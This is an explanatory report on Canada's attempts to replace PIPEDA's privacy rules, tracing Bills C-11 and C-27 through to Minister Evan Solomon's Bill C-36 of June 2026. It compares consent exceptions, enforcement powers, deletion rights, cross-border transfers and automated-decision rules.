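# Evan Solomon and the reform of Canada's federal privacy law after Bill C-27

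## What Bill C-27 proposed and why it died (2020 to January 2025)

Businesses in Canada handle personal information under the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which Parliament passed in 2000. On 15 June 2026, Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, tabled Bill C-36 to replace the act's privacy rules. The bill, which is still before Parliament, is the third attempt to replace them. Bill C-11 lapsed in 2021, and Bill C-27 lapsed in January 2025 after a committee of MPs had spent a year on it.

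### The law now in force

PIPEDA covers private-sector organizations that collect, use or disclose personal information in the course of commercial activity. Personal information means information about an identifiable individual, which can include a loan record or blood type as well as a name. The law also protects employees of federally regulated businesses, such as banks, airlines and telephone companies. A separate statute, the Privacy Act, covers federal departments.

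The basic rule in Department of Justice Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000) is consent, which is valid only if the people a company deals with could reasonably be expected to understand the nature, purpose and consequences of what they are agreeing to. The Act lists many exceptions, most of them specific, including fraud investigations, emergencies that threaten someone's life, debt collection, court orders and some scholarly research. None is a general allowance for a company's own business interests. Even with consent, the company's purpose must be one that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

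The law is weak on enforcement. The Privacy Commissioner, an independent officer of Parliament (Philippe Dufresne since June 2022), can investigate a complaint from the public or initiate one on reasonable grounds. The Commissioner can summon witnesses, take evidence under oath, demand documents and enter business premises. But the investigation ends in a report with findings and recommendations, which a company may decline to follow. The complainant can then apply to the Federal Court. The Commissioner can also apply, but needs the complainant's consent if someone else brought the complaint. Only the court can order the company to change its practices or pay damages. A few offences, such as knowingly failing to report a serious data breach or obstructing an investigation, carry fines of up to $100,000, but the Commissioner cannot impose them.

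Going to court is slow and expensive for a small office. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada spent $771,000 on outside lawyers in 2023–24, more than double the year before, according to its *Consolidated issue sheets for a general information session (ETHI)* (2025), briefing notes for an appearance before MPs. Five court cases accounted for the increase. The office's whole budget for 2025–26 was $38.4 million, which also had to cover complaints against the federal government.

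A recent case shows how much the Commissioner can achieve without the power to issue orders. In January 2026 Dufresne opened an investigation into X Corp. and xAI, the companies behind the Grok chatbot, after reports that people were using it to make millions of sexualized fake images. In June the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada announced in *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) that both companies had broken PIPEDA. Dufresne had recommended that xAI suspend the image generator until it could demonstrate safeguards. The companies refused but agreed to quarterly reports and outside audits, according to the law firm MLT Aikins' *What the OPC's Grok decision means for your organization*. They had also added safeguards during the investigation, so the process had some effect, but the companies chose which recommendations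 to accept.

Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia have private-sector privacy laws that the federal government has recognized as "substantially similar" to PIPEDA. A business under one of those laws is generally exempt from PIPEDA when it handles information within the province. However, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *PIPEDA requirements in brief*, PIPEDA always applies to federally regulated businesses and to personal information that crosses a provincial or national border in the course of business. For example, a Montreal shop's local customer list falls under Quebec's law, but PIPEDA applies once the shop sends that list to a marketing firm in Toronto. A bank in Montreal is subject to PIPEDA because banks are federally regulated.

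### The first attempt

Navdeep Bains, then the industry minister, introduced Bill C-11 on 17 November 2020. It contained a new privacy statute and a tribunal to help enforce it, and no law on AI. MPs debated it on three days over the next five months and never voted on it. The official record, the Parliament of Canada's *C-11, 43rd Parliament, 2nd session*, shows the last debate on 19 April 2021 and the end of that Parliament on 15 August 2021, when dissolution for an election killed the bill. (The timeline by the law firm Gowling WLG (2026) has Parliament dissolving on 15 April, four days before that last debate.)

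### Three acts in one bill

François-Philippe Champagne, Bains's successor, introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. The bill kept most of C-11 and added an AI statute. It proposed three acts: the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), an act to create the tribunal, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, by Library of Parliament analysts Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2022), is the fullest neutral account.

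The CPPA kept consent as the default and required companies to explain in plain language what information they would collect, how and why they would collect it, the foreseeable consequences, and who else might receive it. It also added exceptions to consent. The most important covered activities in which a company had a "legitimate interest" that outweighed any potential adverse effect on the person. A reasonable person had to expect the use, and the company could not use the information to influence someone's behaviour or decisions. The company also had to assess the likely harm in writing, take reasonable steps to reduce it, and give the Commissioner a copy of the assessment on request.

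Individuals would have gained three rights:

- They could ask a company to delete their information, subject to exceptions for legal duties, contracts and some other cases.
- They could ask for an explanation when software had made or supported a decision with a significant impact on them. The company would have to name the type of information used, its source and the main factors. It would not have to let the person argue the decision with an employee.
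- They could have their information moved to another organization, but only where both organizations belonged to a "data mobility framework" that later regulations would set up.

Daniel Therrien, Dufresne's predecessor, had already criticized this scheme in C-11 for allowing new commercial uses without consent while giving privacy and commerce equal weight. He argued that commerce should operate within a framework of rights. C-27 kept essentially the same purpose clause. It added a preamble linking privacy to dignity and fundamental freedoms, but this did little to answer his criticism because the preamble belonged to the bill and would not have appeared in the CPPA.

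The bill broke with PIPEDA much more sharply on enforcement. After investigating a complaint, the Commissioner could hold a formal inquiry, then order a company to comply with the law or to stop breaking it. The Federal Court could enforce such an order as its own. The Commissioner could also recommend a financial penalty for violations of many of the main duties, but the power to impose it would belong to the Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal, a new body created by the second act. Cabinet would appoint its three to six members, at least three of them with experience in information and privacy law. The tribunal would hear appeals from the Commissioner's findings and orders and could substitute its own. It could also impose a penalty on appeal when the Commissioner had not recommended one. A company could then challenge the tribunal's decision only through judicial review in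 the Federal Court system. People harmed by a violation could sue for damages, but only after the Commissioner or the tribunal had found against the company or a court had fined it.

The third act, AIDA, covered private-sector AI systems and imposed heavier duties for those it called "high-impact". Whoever was responsible for a system had to determine whether it was high-impact. If it was, they had to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, then monitor whether their measures worked. Organizations that ran such systems or made them available had to publish a plain-language description of them. The responsible party also had to notify the minister if use of a system caused, or was likely to cause, "material harm". The minister could order an audit at the company's expense and, where there was a serious risk of imminent harm, order the company to stop using the system.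 The act provided for an AI and Data Commissioner, but the minister would designate a senior official for the role, who would not be an independent officer like the Privacy Commissioner.

The ceilings on fines and penalties, for organizations, were far above PIPEDA's:

| Law | Breach | Maximum | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPEDA | Listed offences | $100,000 | A court |
| CPPA | Breach of listed privacy duties | $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue, whichever is higher | The tribunal |
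| CPPA | Listed offences, including defying an order | $25 million or 5%, whichever is higher | A court |
| AIDA | Breach of the duties on AI systems | $10 million or 3%, whichever is higher | A court |
| AIDA | General offences, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm that then causes it | $25 million or 5%, whichever is higher | A court |

For a company with $2 billion in revenue, the 3% ceiling comes to $60 million, six hundred times the most that PIPEDA allows.

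The government defended the package on grounds of trust and trade. In the second-reading debate of November 2022, it argued that the economic gains from digital technology depended on consumers' confidence in the digital marketplace (openparliament.ca, 2022). A later briefing for ministers, the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, added that the drafters had taken account of how the bill would work alongside Quebec's newer privacy law, Law 25, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Compatibility with European law mattered to business because the EU has treated PIPEDA as adequate protection since 2001, which lets companies bring personal data from Europe to Canada without special contracts. That status was due for reassessment when Champagne tabled the bill.

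### A year in committee

A federal bill passes through the same stages in each house. First reading is its introduction. At second reading, members debate the bill's principle and vote on whether to send it to a committee. The committee can hear witnesses, reviews the text clause by clause and may amend it. The bill then returns to the full house for report stage and third reading, and the other house repeats the process. Royal Assent makes the bill law, although cabinet may still have to set the date when parts of it take effect.

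C-27 took ten months to pass second reading. MPs approved it on 24 April 2023 in two votes, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, and the House of Commons industry committee began work on it that September. The Parliament of Canada's record of the bill, *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*, lists 34 committee meetings, the last on 26 September 2024.

The hearings started badly. Champagne had accepted that the bill needed improvement and set out changes in a letter of 5 October 2023, after the committee had begun meeting. Department officials then admitted that the letter did not contain the final wording. The Conservative Rick Perkins asked how anyone could testify about legal text they had not seen, and Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party (NDP) called the affair "a train wreck for no reason". IT World Canada's *Opposition still demands full wording of planned federal privacy, AI laws* reported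 that witnesses had been phoning MPs to ask what they were supposed to testify about.

Even AIDA's final wording would have left large gaps. The bill did not define a high-impact system or material harm, and it set no amounts for administrative penalties, leaving all of that to regulations made after Parliament had voted. The preamble's justification was that an "agile regulatory framework" would make compliance easier and promote innovation. That is a fair reason to leave technical detail to regulations, but a weaker one for leaving out which systems the law's main duties apply to. Civil liberties groups raised concerns about fundamental rights, and the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, proposed 19 amendments and said the government should "consider withdrawing" the bill.

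But the committee stalled on the tribunal, not on AIDA. The Conservatives moved an amendment, CPC-9, to give the tribunal's powers to the Privacy Commissioner, with appeals going straight to court. Perkins called the tribunal an added layer of bureaucracy, ineffective in some of the same ways as the existing Competition Tribunal. One argument for the tribunal was that the bill's design kept the official who investigated a company from also setting its penalty. Neither side had moved by 23 September 2024, when the committee agreed unanimously to set the bill aside until 21 October and study credit card practices while the parties negotiated, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #135 for Industry, Science and Technology*.

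The committee had one more meeting on C-27 before the break, three days later. The chair told the two officials who had come to answer questions that members were unlikely to ask any, and let them go within half an hour. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2024), members spent much of that time on Conservative motions about a green technology fund and subsidies for electric vehicles. The committee was still on clause 2 of a 40-clause bill. Clause 2 contained the entire CPPA, so the committee was further along than the clause number suggests, but AIDA was clause 39. Masse doubted that there was time left to get the AI part through both houses and wanted to save the privacy part, on which the parties were close. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology*, he called the tribunal "the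 major blocking point".

Champagne had just told reporters that the opposition parties had done everything possible for over a year to slow the bill down, while Masse said the government side had been delaying. Ryan Turnbull, the minister's parliamentary secretary, conceded an "impasse" but rejected the word "filibuster". There is some support for Masse's version. The opposition outvoted the Liberals six to five twice that morning and could well have won a vote on CPC-9, so the Liberals had a reason to keep talking. But the Conservatives were plainly happy to spend the committee's time on other things.

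### Prorogation

The record lists no further meeting on the bill, on 21 October or later. On 6 January 2025 the Governor General, on the prime minister's advice, prorogued Parliament. Prorogation ends a session without calling an election, but its effect on pending bills is much the same as that of the dissolution that ended C-11, which closed the whole Parliament. Any bill that has not received Royal Assent when the session closes drops off the Order Paper, the House's list of pending business. Mondaq's *Federal privacy reform* notes that prorogation halted every bill on that list and ended the committee's clause-by-clause review.

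C-27 had not reached report stage or the Senate. The amendments the committee had already agreed on lapsed with the bill, and PIPEDA stayed in force. Any minister who wanted to replace it would have to start again with a new bill at first reading.

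## What Solomon promised before the bill appeared (May 2025 to June 2026)

Prime Minister Mark Carney made Evan Solomon, a former broadcaster, Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation in May 2025. Solomon was responsible for promoting AI and for private-sector privacy law, which Bains and Champagne had handled as industry ministers. In his mandate letter, Carney told cabinet members to raise productivity by "deploying AI at scale", as BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* reported. Solomon's own priorities were to build up the AI industry, speed up adoption, win public trust and keep the technology under Canadian control. He later told the House ethics committee that updating the privacy law was "part of my remit", according to the House of Commons' *Evidence, Number 026* (2026).

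### Part of C-27, by late fall

Solomon gave his first speech as minister on 10 June 2025, at an Ottawa event held by the think tank Canada 2020. He said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" so that the economy could benefit from AI. His regulatory focus would be data protection and privacy. He said Bill C-27 was "not gone", but the government had to re-examine it. Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* mentions a plan to regulate in steps but gives no date for a new bill. BetaKit reported that privacy and data would come first.

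Two weeks later, on 23 June, Solomon said the government would not bring back AIDA, the AI part of C-27, in full, but was considering which parts to revive and would consult before introducing any new AI rules (Hemmadi, 2025, *Liberals won't reintroduce old AI law but will address copyright issues*). He had already explained this caution in his speech earlier that month, saying that international limits on AI had not worked and that the United States and China did not want to accept any.

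In August Solomon said he had used a Google AI tool to brief himself on C-27, and praised the tool's accuracy. Reevely (2025) repeated the steps for the news site The Logic, and two of the three resulting briefings were misleading about a core feature of the bill.

Solomon first gave a target date on 16 September 2025, when he told reporters after a cabinet meeting that he hoped to table the new legislation by "late fall". He said it would not revive all of C-27, "but part of it", particularly the first two acts, which covered privacy and the tribunal. He gave no clear timeline for AI legislation and did not say whether it would be a separate bill, according to The Hill Times' *Canada remains at the ‘wrong end of the data vacuum’*.

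*What 2026 may bring for Canada's federal privacy reform efforts* (LaCasse, 2026), an article for a professional association of privacy specialists, reports that many observers thought C-27 would have had a better chance without AIDA, its AI part. Dropping AIDA would have made the new bill shorter and less contested. But it would not have settled the dispute over the tribunal, which had stopped C-27 in committee, and Solomon's September outline appeared to keep the tribunal.

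### What went in and what moved out

At a conference on technology governance in Montreal on 23 October 2025, Solomon promised to deal with more subjects: "data transfer and chain of custody", sensitive data about children, and deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of real people. He insisted that legislation would come but was vague about when. "Minority governments have their own climate," he said, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon teases new AI laws*.

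In an interview around the same time, he said the privacy bill might include a right to delete deepfakes and age limits on access to parts of AI chatbots. He raised the age limits amid American lawsuits by parents whose teenagers had died by suicide after using chatbots. According to Global News' *Age restrictions for AI chatbots may be in new privacy bill*, Solomon still rejected broad AI regulation but was open to acting on specific, urgent problems.

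The Government of Canada's *Budget 2025 Annex 5* (2025), part of the federal budget of 4 November, then proposed adding one piece of C-27, the right to data mobility, directly to PIPEDA. The government put the amendment in Bill C-15, the budget implementation bill, which received Royal Assent on 26 March 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *Bill C-15 raises capital gains exemption to $1.25 million* (2026). That was almost three months before Solomon tabled a privacy bill.

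The new right was narrow and, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Issue sheets on Bill C-15* (2026), nearly identical to the version in C-27. Like that version, it covers only organizations that cabinet names in regulations, whereas Quebec and the European Union give people a similar right against any organization their privacy laws cover. McCarthy Tétrault's *Move It, Move It* explained that banking would come first. A customer might be able to send bank records to a budgeting app, but could not make a retailer hand over a purchase history until cabinet wrote rules for retail. Dufresne supported the change in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada to the Standing Senate Committee* (2025) and asked for a say in those rules.

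The Grok affair of January 2026 made deepfakes a more urgent issue, but Solomon had already raised them in connection with the privacy bill. On 23 January a reporter asked him about the sexualized images that people were making with the chatbot. He answered that he was "very interested in things like the right to deletion" and that the bill could include a right to delete deepfakes, according to a Canadian Press report carried by the radio station CJME. He had said much the same three months earlier. He was still tentative on 5 February, when he told the ethics committee that he hoped the bill would deal with part of the problem.

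Several ministers also shared responsibility. A justice bill, C-16, would make it a crime to share some sexual deepfakes. Solomon said in January that Marc Miller, the culture minister, would introduce a separate bill on online harms. By April Miller was also telling reporters that the government was "seriously" considering a ban or moratorium on young people's use of chatbots, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Mulls Age Restrictions on AI Chatbots and Social Media* (2026). Solomon had suggested age limits for the privacy bill six months earlier.

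Automated decision-making moved the other way, from AI law towards privacy law. Solomon told the ethics committee in February that transparency and bias in automated decision-making were among the things "we're looking at in our legislation". Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told LaCasse that a general AI bill was unlikely, but that a privacy bill could address harm to consumers from automated decisions.

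Solomon did not mention surveillance pricing, the use of someone's personal information to set the price they are offered, in any of these statements. The New Democrat Avi Lewis called for a ban in April 2026, according to the National Post's *Avi Lewis wants to ban 'surveillance' pricing*. After the bill was public, Solomon said the government had to be "super careful" about such a ban, according to paNOW's *Ottawa’s new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026). In his earlier statements, he also did not settle what would happen to consent or say whether the bill would revive C-27's legitimate interest exception.

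### Six months late

Solomon missed the September target by just under six months, measured from the last day of fall, 21 December 2025. In *Canada's 2026 privacy priorities*, the law firm Osler had taken the November budget announcement as a signal that a privacy statute and a companion tribunal bill would arrive in late 2025 or early 2026. On 3 December Solomon told another committee that the department was working on privacy legislation but gave no date. By February 2026, according to Scassa, there had been public statements that the bill would arrive before Parliament's summer break, and rumours that it would arrive by the end of March.

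The bill came eleven weeks after the rumoured date but met the looser one. On 15 June, The Wire Report's *Liberals to introduce law guaranteeing ‘right to privacy’ on Monday* (2026) described Solomon as set to "beat the parliamentary buzzer".

The national AI strategy was also delayed. In September 2025 Solomon promised it by the end of the year, and in October he said it could come in January. Global News' *Ottawa’s ‘refreshed’ AI strategy delayed to next year, minister says* (2025) reported that in December he moved it to "the new year" without explaining why. In February it was coming "very soon". Carney launched it on 4 June 2026, eleven days before the privacy bill.

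The only specific explanation for the bill's delay is second-hand. Constantine Karbaliotis, a privacy lawyer, told LaCasse he had heard that a bill was ready before Christmas but that concerns about data sovereignty may have held it up. The timing fits, since Carney had set out a data sovereignty agenda in November, but Solomon's October remark about minority government suggests another possible cause.

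### What others asked for

Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner, had the most detailed list. He gave the ethics committee seven priorities for PIPEDA in May 2026, in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Letter to the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* (2026):

- power for the Commissioner to issue binding orders, impose financial penalties and audit companies proactively
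- recognition of privacy as a fundamental right
- a duty to consider children's best interests, and a code of practice for their privacy
- rules for data that companies have stripped of identifying details
- a right to have personal information deleted or "de-listed"
- privacy protections built into products from the start, with written assessments for high-risk activities
- rules for personal information that leaves Canada

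The same seven points appeared in his office's January briefing notes, so the government had them well before it tabled the bill. The first would have given the Commissioner the power to penalize companies, which C-27 had reserved for the tribunal. Scassa also wanted the tribunal dropped.

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) was more worried about consent. Its representative Tamir Israel told The Hill Times in September 2025 that C-27's exceptions to consent should be narrowed or removed, because a company that needs no consent has no reason to avoid uses that people dislike. He also wanted penalties comparable to the profits from misusing data. The CCLA still wanted AI legislation, but in a separate bill. Senator Colin Deacon agreed that Canada should update PIPEDA first and take its time over AI rules.

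Much of the technology industry's public comment focused on growth. Benjamin Bergen, president of the lobby group Council of Canadian Innovators, welcomed Solomon's approach in June 2025 but wanted Canadian companies to sell AI tools, in addition to Canadians using them. An investment director at Scale AI, a federally funded industry group, praised the "shift from regulation to adoption". But Mike Murchison, who runs the AI company Ada, proposed bringing back C-27 with provisions to widen access to AI.

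### Trust as a reason for privacy law

AI for All, the national strategy, gave the bill an economic purpose. The Government of Canada (2026) called the new privacy law a key element in advancing the strategy. The reasoning is that privacy law makes people confident about how companies handle their data, that confident people use AI, and that wider use makes the economy more productive. Solomon linked trust to use in February, when he told the ethics committee, "People have to trust this stuff or they're not going to use it."

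The idea is plausible, but he offered the committee no figures to support it. The consultation for the strategy drew about 11,300 participants, who gave 64,600 responses to 26 questions. Because these people chose to take part, their responses can show what worries them but not how many Canadians avoid AI because of weak privacy law, or would start using it under a stronger one. The Bloc Québécois MP Luc Thériault also objected that the department had accepted anonymous submissions, so nobody could be sure they came from real people, and had then used AI to analyze them. Solomon replied that AI had cut the work from eight months to eight days and had not determined the outcome.

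Global News also cited a poll in which 85% of Canadians said governments should regulate AI. The poll is good evidence that people want rules, but they can want rules for a product they already use. A better test would compare AI use in Quebec, which already has a stricter privacy law, with use in similar provinces.

Solomon's own proposals suggest that lack of trust is only one obstacle to AI adoption. He proposed tax credits to help small businesses adopt AI, and told MPs that companies also needed computing power and skilled staff. The economic benefit of adoption is also uncertain. Solomon said it could raise Canada's gross domestic product by up to 8%, but BetaKit contrasted this with a study of 7,000 workplaces that found limited productivity gains from chatbots.

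If trust does depend on how data is handled, the government's other bills matter too. On the morning of the strategy's launch, the law professor Geist (2026) pointed out in *New privacy rights in the morning, mandatory metadata retention in the afternoon* that the government was also pressing MPs to pass Bill C-22. That bill would make companies keep metadata, the records of a communication other than its content, such as its time and the parties to it. Geist argued that this undercut the strategy. The objection is strong on the government's own terms, because someone worried about stored data has reason to worry about data that companies must store by law.

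### Keeping data under Canadian law

Data sovereignty was the other link between privacy and the AI agenda. Solomon defined it for the ethics committee as the capacity to choose where Canada builds and to keep the country under Canadian law, and called it "a form of safety". He said it did not mean isolation. In practice, the term covered two different policies: paying for data centres and computing power in Canada, and controlling what happens to personal information when it leaves the country.

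The Conservative MP Michael Cooper challenged the first over Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models. The previous government had committed up to $240 million towards a data centre for Cohere, and Cooper told Solomon that the money had gone to CoreWeave, an American company, to build and operate the centre. Solomon did not dispute this and answered that the centre was in Canada and that Cohere was Canadian. A data centre in Canada is subject to Canadian law, but a foreign operator is also subject to the law of its own country, so the project met only part of his definition.

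The second policy fit a privacy bill better. Karbaliotis expected new duties to assess risks before sending data abroad, perhaps modelled on Quebec's. He thought Europe would welcome them because it had long worried about where European data might go after reaching Canada. The European Commission had renewed its approval of Canadian privacy law in January 2024, citing C-27 as a significant factor. Karbaliotis called that renewal a "fundamental mistake" because it removed much of the pressure on MPs to act. As he expected, Bill C-36 would require risk assessments before transfers out of Canada, according to Canadian Government Executive's *Ottawa moves to modernize privacy rules for the AI era*.

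### Promoter and sponsor

Solomon said in June 2025 that the balance between innovation and regulation was "incredibly tricky". In the same speech he proposed using government to "champion our champions", and gave Cohere as an example. He was also rewriting the privacy law that Cohere must follow. This overlap is not improper in itself, because industry ministers sponsored both earlier bills and the Privacy Commissioner is independent of the minister.

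The greater risk is that business has more influence over the drafting. Andrew Clement, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found that the previous government consulted 216 businesses and industry groups on C-27, along with 28 academic organizations and nine civil society groups. In a similar complaint, 160 academics, lawyers and organizations said Solomon's consultation on the AI strategy put business interests first and left human rights and civil liberties representatives off the task force. When Thériault asked how many of them he had met, Solomon said he did not know who they were.

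Solomon's two jobs fit together as long as stronger privacy leads to more use of AI, but they conflict when a protection makes AI harder to build. Since February 2025, for example, Dufresne had been investigating whether X had used Canadians' personal information properly to train Grok. A strict consent rule for training data might reassure the public while raising costs for Cohere and other Canadian developers. Separate ministers could have debated that trade-off in cabinet, but Solomon was responsible for both sides.

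## What Bill C-36 would change for people and companies (tabled June 2026)

Bill C-36 reuses most of C-27's privacy rules, many of them word for word. According to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation*, the bill would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (PPCDA) and remove the privacy provisions from PIPEDA, the rest of which would become the Electronic Documents Act. Gowling WLG's *From CPPA (Bill C-27) to PPCDA (Bill C-36)* (2026) compares the new rules side by side with PIPEDA and with C-27 as Champagne first tabled it.

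| Subject | PIPEDA | C-27 | C-36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of privacy | A right | A right | A fundamental right |
| Consent | The default, with exceptions | The default, with a detailed notice in plain language | Same as C-27 |
| Legitimate interest exception | None | For collecting and using data | Also for disclosing it |
| Children's information | No separate category | Sensitive | Sensitive, with a child defined as anyone under 18 |
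| Deletion on request | No express right | A right, with exceptions | A right, with one broader exception |
| Data mobility | Added in March 2026, for organizations that cabinet names | For organizations that cabinet names | Same as C-27 |
| Data leaving Canada | Company stays responsible for data it sends out for processing | Similar, plus a public notice about transfers | Risk assessment before each transfer or disclosure |

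### A stronger word for privacy

Clause 5 of the PPCDA calls privacy a "fundamental right", as Dufresne had asked. The same sentence still pairs that right with companies' need to use personal information for appropriate purposes, so Therrien's complaint that C-11 gave privacy and commerce equal weight applies to this bill too. The word "fundamental" could matter when a regulator or judge must choose between two readings of a rule. But clause 77 would also require the Commission, the new regulator, to consider economic growth, competition and innovation where relevant. C-27's list of factors for the Privacy Commissioner did not include them.

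A change to the definition of personal information may have more practical effect. The definition in C-36 expressly includes information that a company infers about someone. If a pharmacy used software to infer from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, that inference would be her personal information, and she could generally ask to see it.

### Consent and the ways around it

Before asking for consent, a company would have to give the same plain-language explanation that C-27 would have required. Consent would have to be express unless implied consent suited the person's reasonable expectations and the sensitivity of the data. A company could not require people to provide more personal information than a service needs in order to get that service. PIPEDA has versions of most of these rules, but it only recommends express consent, which companies "should generally seek" for information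 that is likely to be sensitive.

Two exceptions in clause 18 would let a company handle personal information without the person's knowledge or consent. One covers activities necessary for providing a product the person has requested, for security or for product safety. The other, which is broader, covers legitimate interests. Both keep C-27's ban on using the information to influence someone's behaviour or decisions, which appears to rule out targeted advertising.

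C-27's legitimate interest exception would have let a furniture store analyze its delivery records to find out why tables arrive broken, but not disclose them to a manufacturer. C-36 would let the store disclose them after describing its interest in writing, carrying out a privacy impact assessment and taking reasonable steps to reduce the risks, perhaps by removing customers' names.

The new version is also looser than C-27's because the company would weigh only "reasonably foreseeable" harm instead of "any potential" harm. It is stricter about paperwork, since C-27 also required a written assessment but C-36 adds the description of the interest and lets regulations set standards for the assessment.

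The Canadian Civil Liberties Association criticized the bill for broad exceptions, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36* (2026). The association had wanted C-27's exceptions narrowed or removed, but the government did the opposite on disclosure. The written assessment partly addresses the criticism. However, the company would still judge the balance itself, and the Commission would see the assessment only on request, so the safeguard depends on how often the Commission requests one.

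Clause 21 contains another exception that matters to AI developers. Like C-27, it would let a company use data without consent for "internal research, analysis and development" if the company first de-identified the data, or changed it so that it no longer directly identifies anyone. A company might rely on this to train a model on its customers' records, but it is unclear whether training a model for sale counts as "internal". A separate exception for publicly available information would cover data collected from public websites only if it is of a kind that regulations specify.

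### Children, deletion and data sent abroad

Companies must meet a higher standard for consent and security when information is sensitive, and they must consider its sensitivity when deciding how long to keep it. C-27 classed all minors' information as sensitive. C-36 lists a child's information as an example of sensitive information, alongside health and biometric data, but its definition depends on "the circumstances". That may let companies argue that a particular detail about a child is not sensitive.

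Dufresne had asked for a duty to consider children's best interests. Clause 77 places that duty on the Commission, where relevant, but not on companies. In October 2025, Solomon had suggested age limits for chatbots, but the PPCDA's provisions on children set none. Bill C-34, the government's online safety bill, puts separate duties on chatbot services, according to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36*.

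Under clause 54, people could demand in writing that a company delete their information if the company had handled it unlawfully, if they had withdrawn consent, or if it was no longer needed for the service they had requested. The company would also have to make sure its service providers deleted their copies. The company could anonymize the information instead, provided this left no reasonably foreseeable risk of identifying the person.

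The new exception would let a company refuse if deletion had an "undue adverse effect" on the company that outweighed the potential harm to the person. An AI developer might argue that removing one person's data would mean retraining a model at great expense. The exception replaces a narrower one in C-27 for data that a company already planned to delete. Unlike C-27's version, it applies to minors' data. A company that used it would have to give its reasons in writing to the person and the Commission.

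Clause 54 does not mention deepfakes, although Solomon had suggested that the bill might let people delete them. It could still help people do so, because the new exception does not apply to information a company has handled unlawfully, and Dufresne found that X and xAI had broken PIPEDA in the Grok case. But the PPCDA does not cover individuals acting for purely personal purposes, so someone who made a deepfake for private use could keep their own copy.

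The data mobility right would still cover only information that a company collected from the person, as it does in PIPEDA, so a bank would not have to send a competitor its own assessment of a customer's credit.

Clause 57 would require a company to carry out a privacy impact assessment before sending data outside Canada, and then to reduce the risks it found, for example through a contract with the recipient. C-27 had no equivalent requirement. The clause has no exemption for small companies or harmless data, so a shop that stored its mailing list with an American email service would need an assessment too, although regulations could keep the process simple. The clause does not require companies to keep data in Canada.

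### When software refuses a loan

PIPEDA has no specific rule on automated decision-making. C-27 would have required companies to explain some automated decisions, and C-36 would also let people respond to those decisions.

The rules cover any technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment, including simple rules-based systems and neural networks, as Blakes' *Third Time's the Charm* points out. A company could not avoid them by having an employee approve the software's recommendation. But they apply only if the result could have "a legal or similarly significant effect" on the person. C-27 used the phrase "significant impact", which was probably broader because the effect did not have to be comparable to a legal one. C-36 does not define its phrase. Refusing someone a job, an apartment or a loan would probably qualify and recommending a film would not, but a personalized price is harder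 to classify.

Under Bill C-36, a bank that uses software to decide on car loans would have to publish a general account of how it uses such systems. If an applicant who was refused a loan asked in writing for an explanation, the bank would have 30 days to reply, with a possible extension of up to 30 more. It would have to say in plain language what type of information it used, where the information came from, and the reasons or main factors behind the refusal. For example, it might answer that a credit bureau had reported two missed payments.

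If she proved that one of those payments was not late, the bank would have to correct its records. She could also write to an employee able to review the decision, which C-27 did not provide for. Clause 63 does not require that employee to change the decision or give new reasons. She could not insist on a conversation, or on having a person decide her application in the first place. European law goes further on that last point by giving people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based "solely on automated processing", as Sookman noted in *CPPA problems and criticisms* (2022).

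Enforcement of the right to an explanation is also weak. If the bank ignored her, she could complain to the regulator, which could order the bank to comply. But clause 113, which lists the breaches that can lead to a financial penalty, includes the duty to publish the general account but not the duty to explain a decision. C-27 had the same gap.

### What AI law leaves out

Bill C-36 neither revives AIDA nor includes an equivalent statute, according to WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the future of Canada's federal private-sector privacy law*. DLA Piper notes that the government had signalled this choice in its national AI strategy, which favoured targeted laws over a general AI act.

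In the loan example, the bank that used the software would have to explain the refusal. The automated decision rules would not require the company that built and sold the software to test it for bias or report harm. Human rights law still prohibits discriminatory lending, but the applicant would first have to suspect discrimination, and an explanation of one refusal cannot show a pattern across thousands of refusals. The PPCDA would not cover AI systems that use no personal information.

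In February, Solomon had raised two problems with automated decisions, transparency and bias. The bill deals mainly with transparency. On bias, clause 75 would allow companies to re-identify people in de-identified data to test whether a system is fair, but would not require such tests.

AI Governance Tracker reports that civil liberties groups such as the CCLA also criticized the bill for doing too little about documented AI harms. The criticism is consistent with the bill's text, but the CCLA had wanted AI rules in a separate bill. Its objection is therefore a stronger argument against the government's decision not to introduce a general AI law than against leaving one out of C-36.

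### Personal prices

According to The Logic, Solomon presented the bill as a measure against surveillance pricing and said companies should not use people's own data against them for "price gouging". He acknowledged that the bill does not mention the practice.

Clause 12 of Bill C-36 would require a company's reasons for using personal information, and its way of using it, to seem appropriate to a reasonable person, even if the individual has consented. Relevant factors include the sensitivity of the information, the company's legitimate needs, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefits. An airline that raised a fare because a customer's messages mentioned a funeral would have trouble passing that test. PIPEDA already has a similar test for a company's purposes, and C-27 had much the same clause as C-36. The main change is that breaking this rule could lead to a financial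 penalty.

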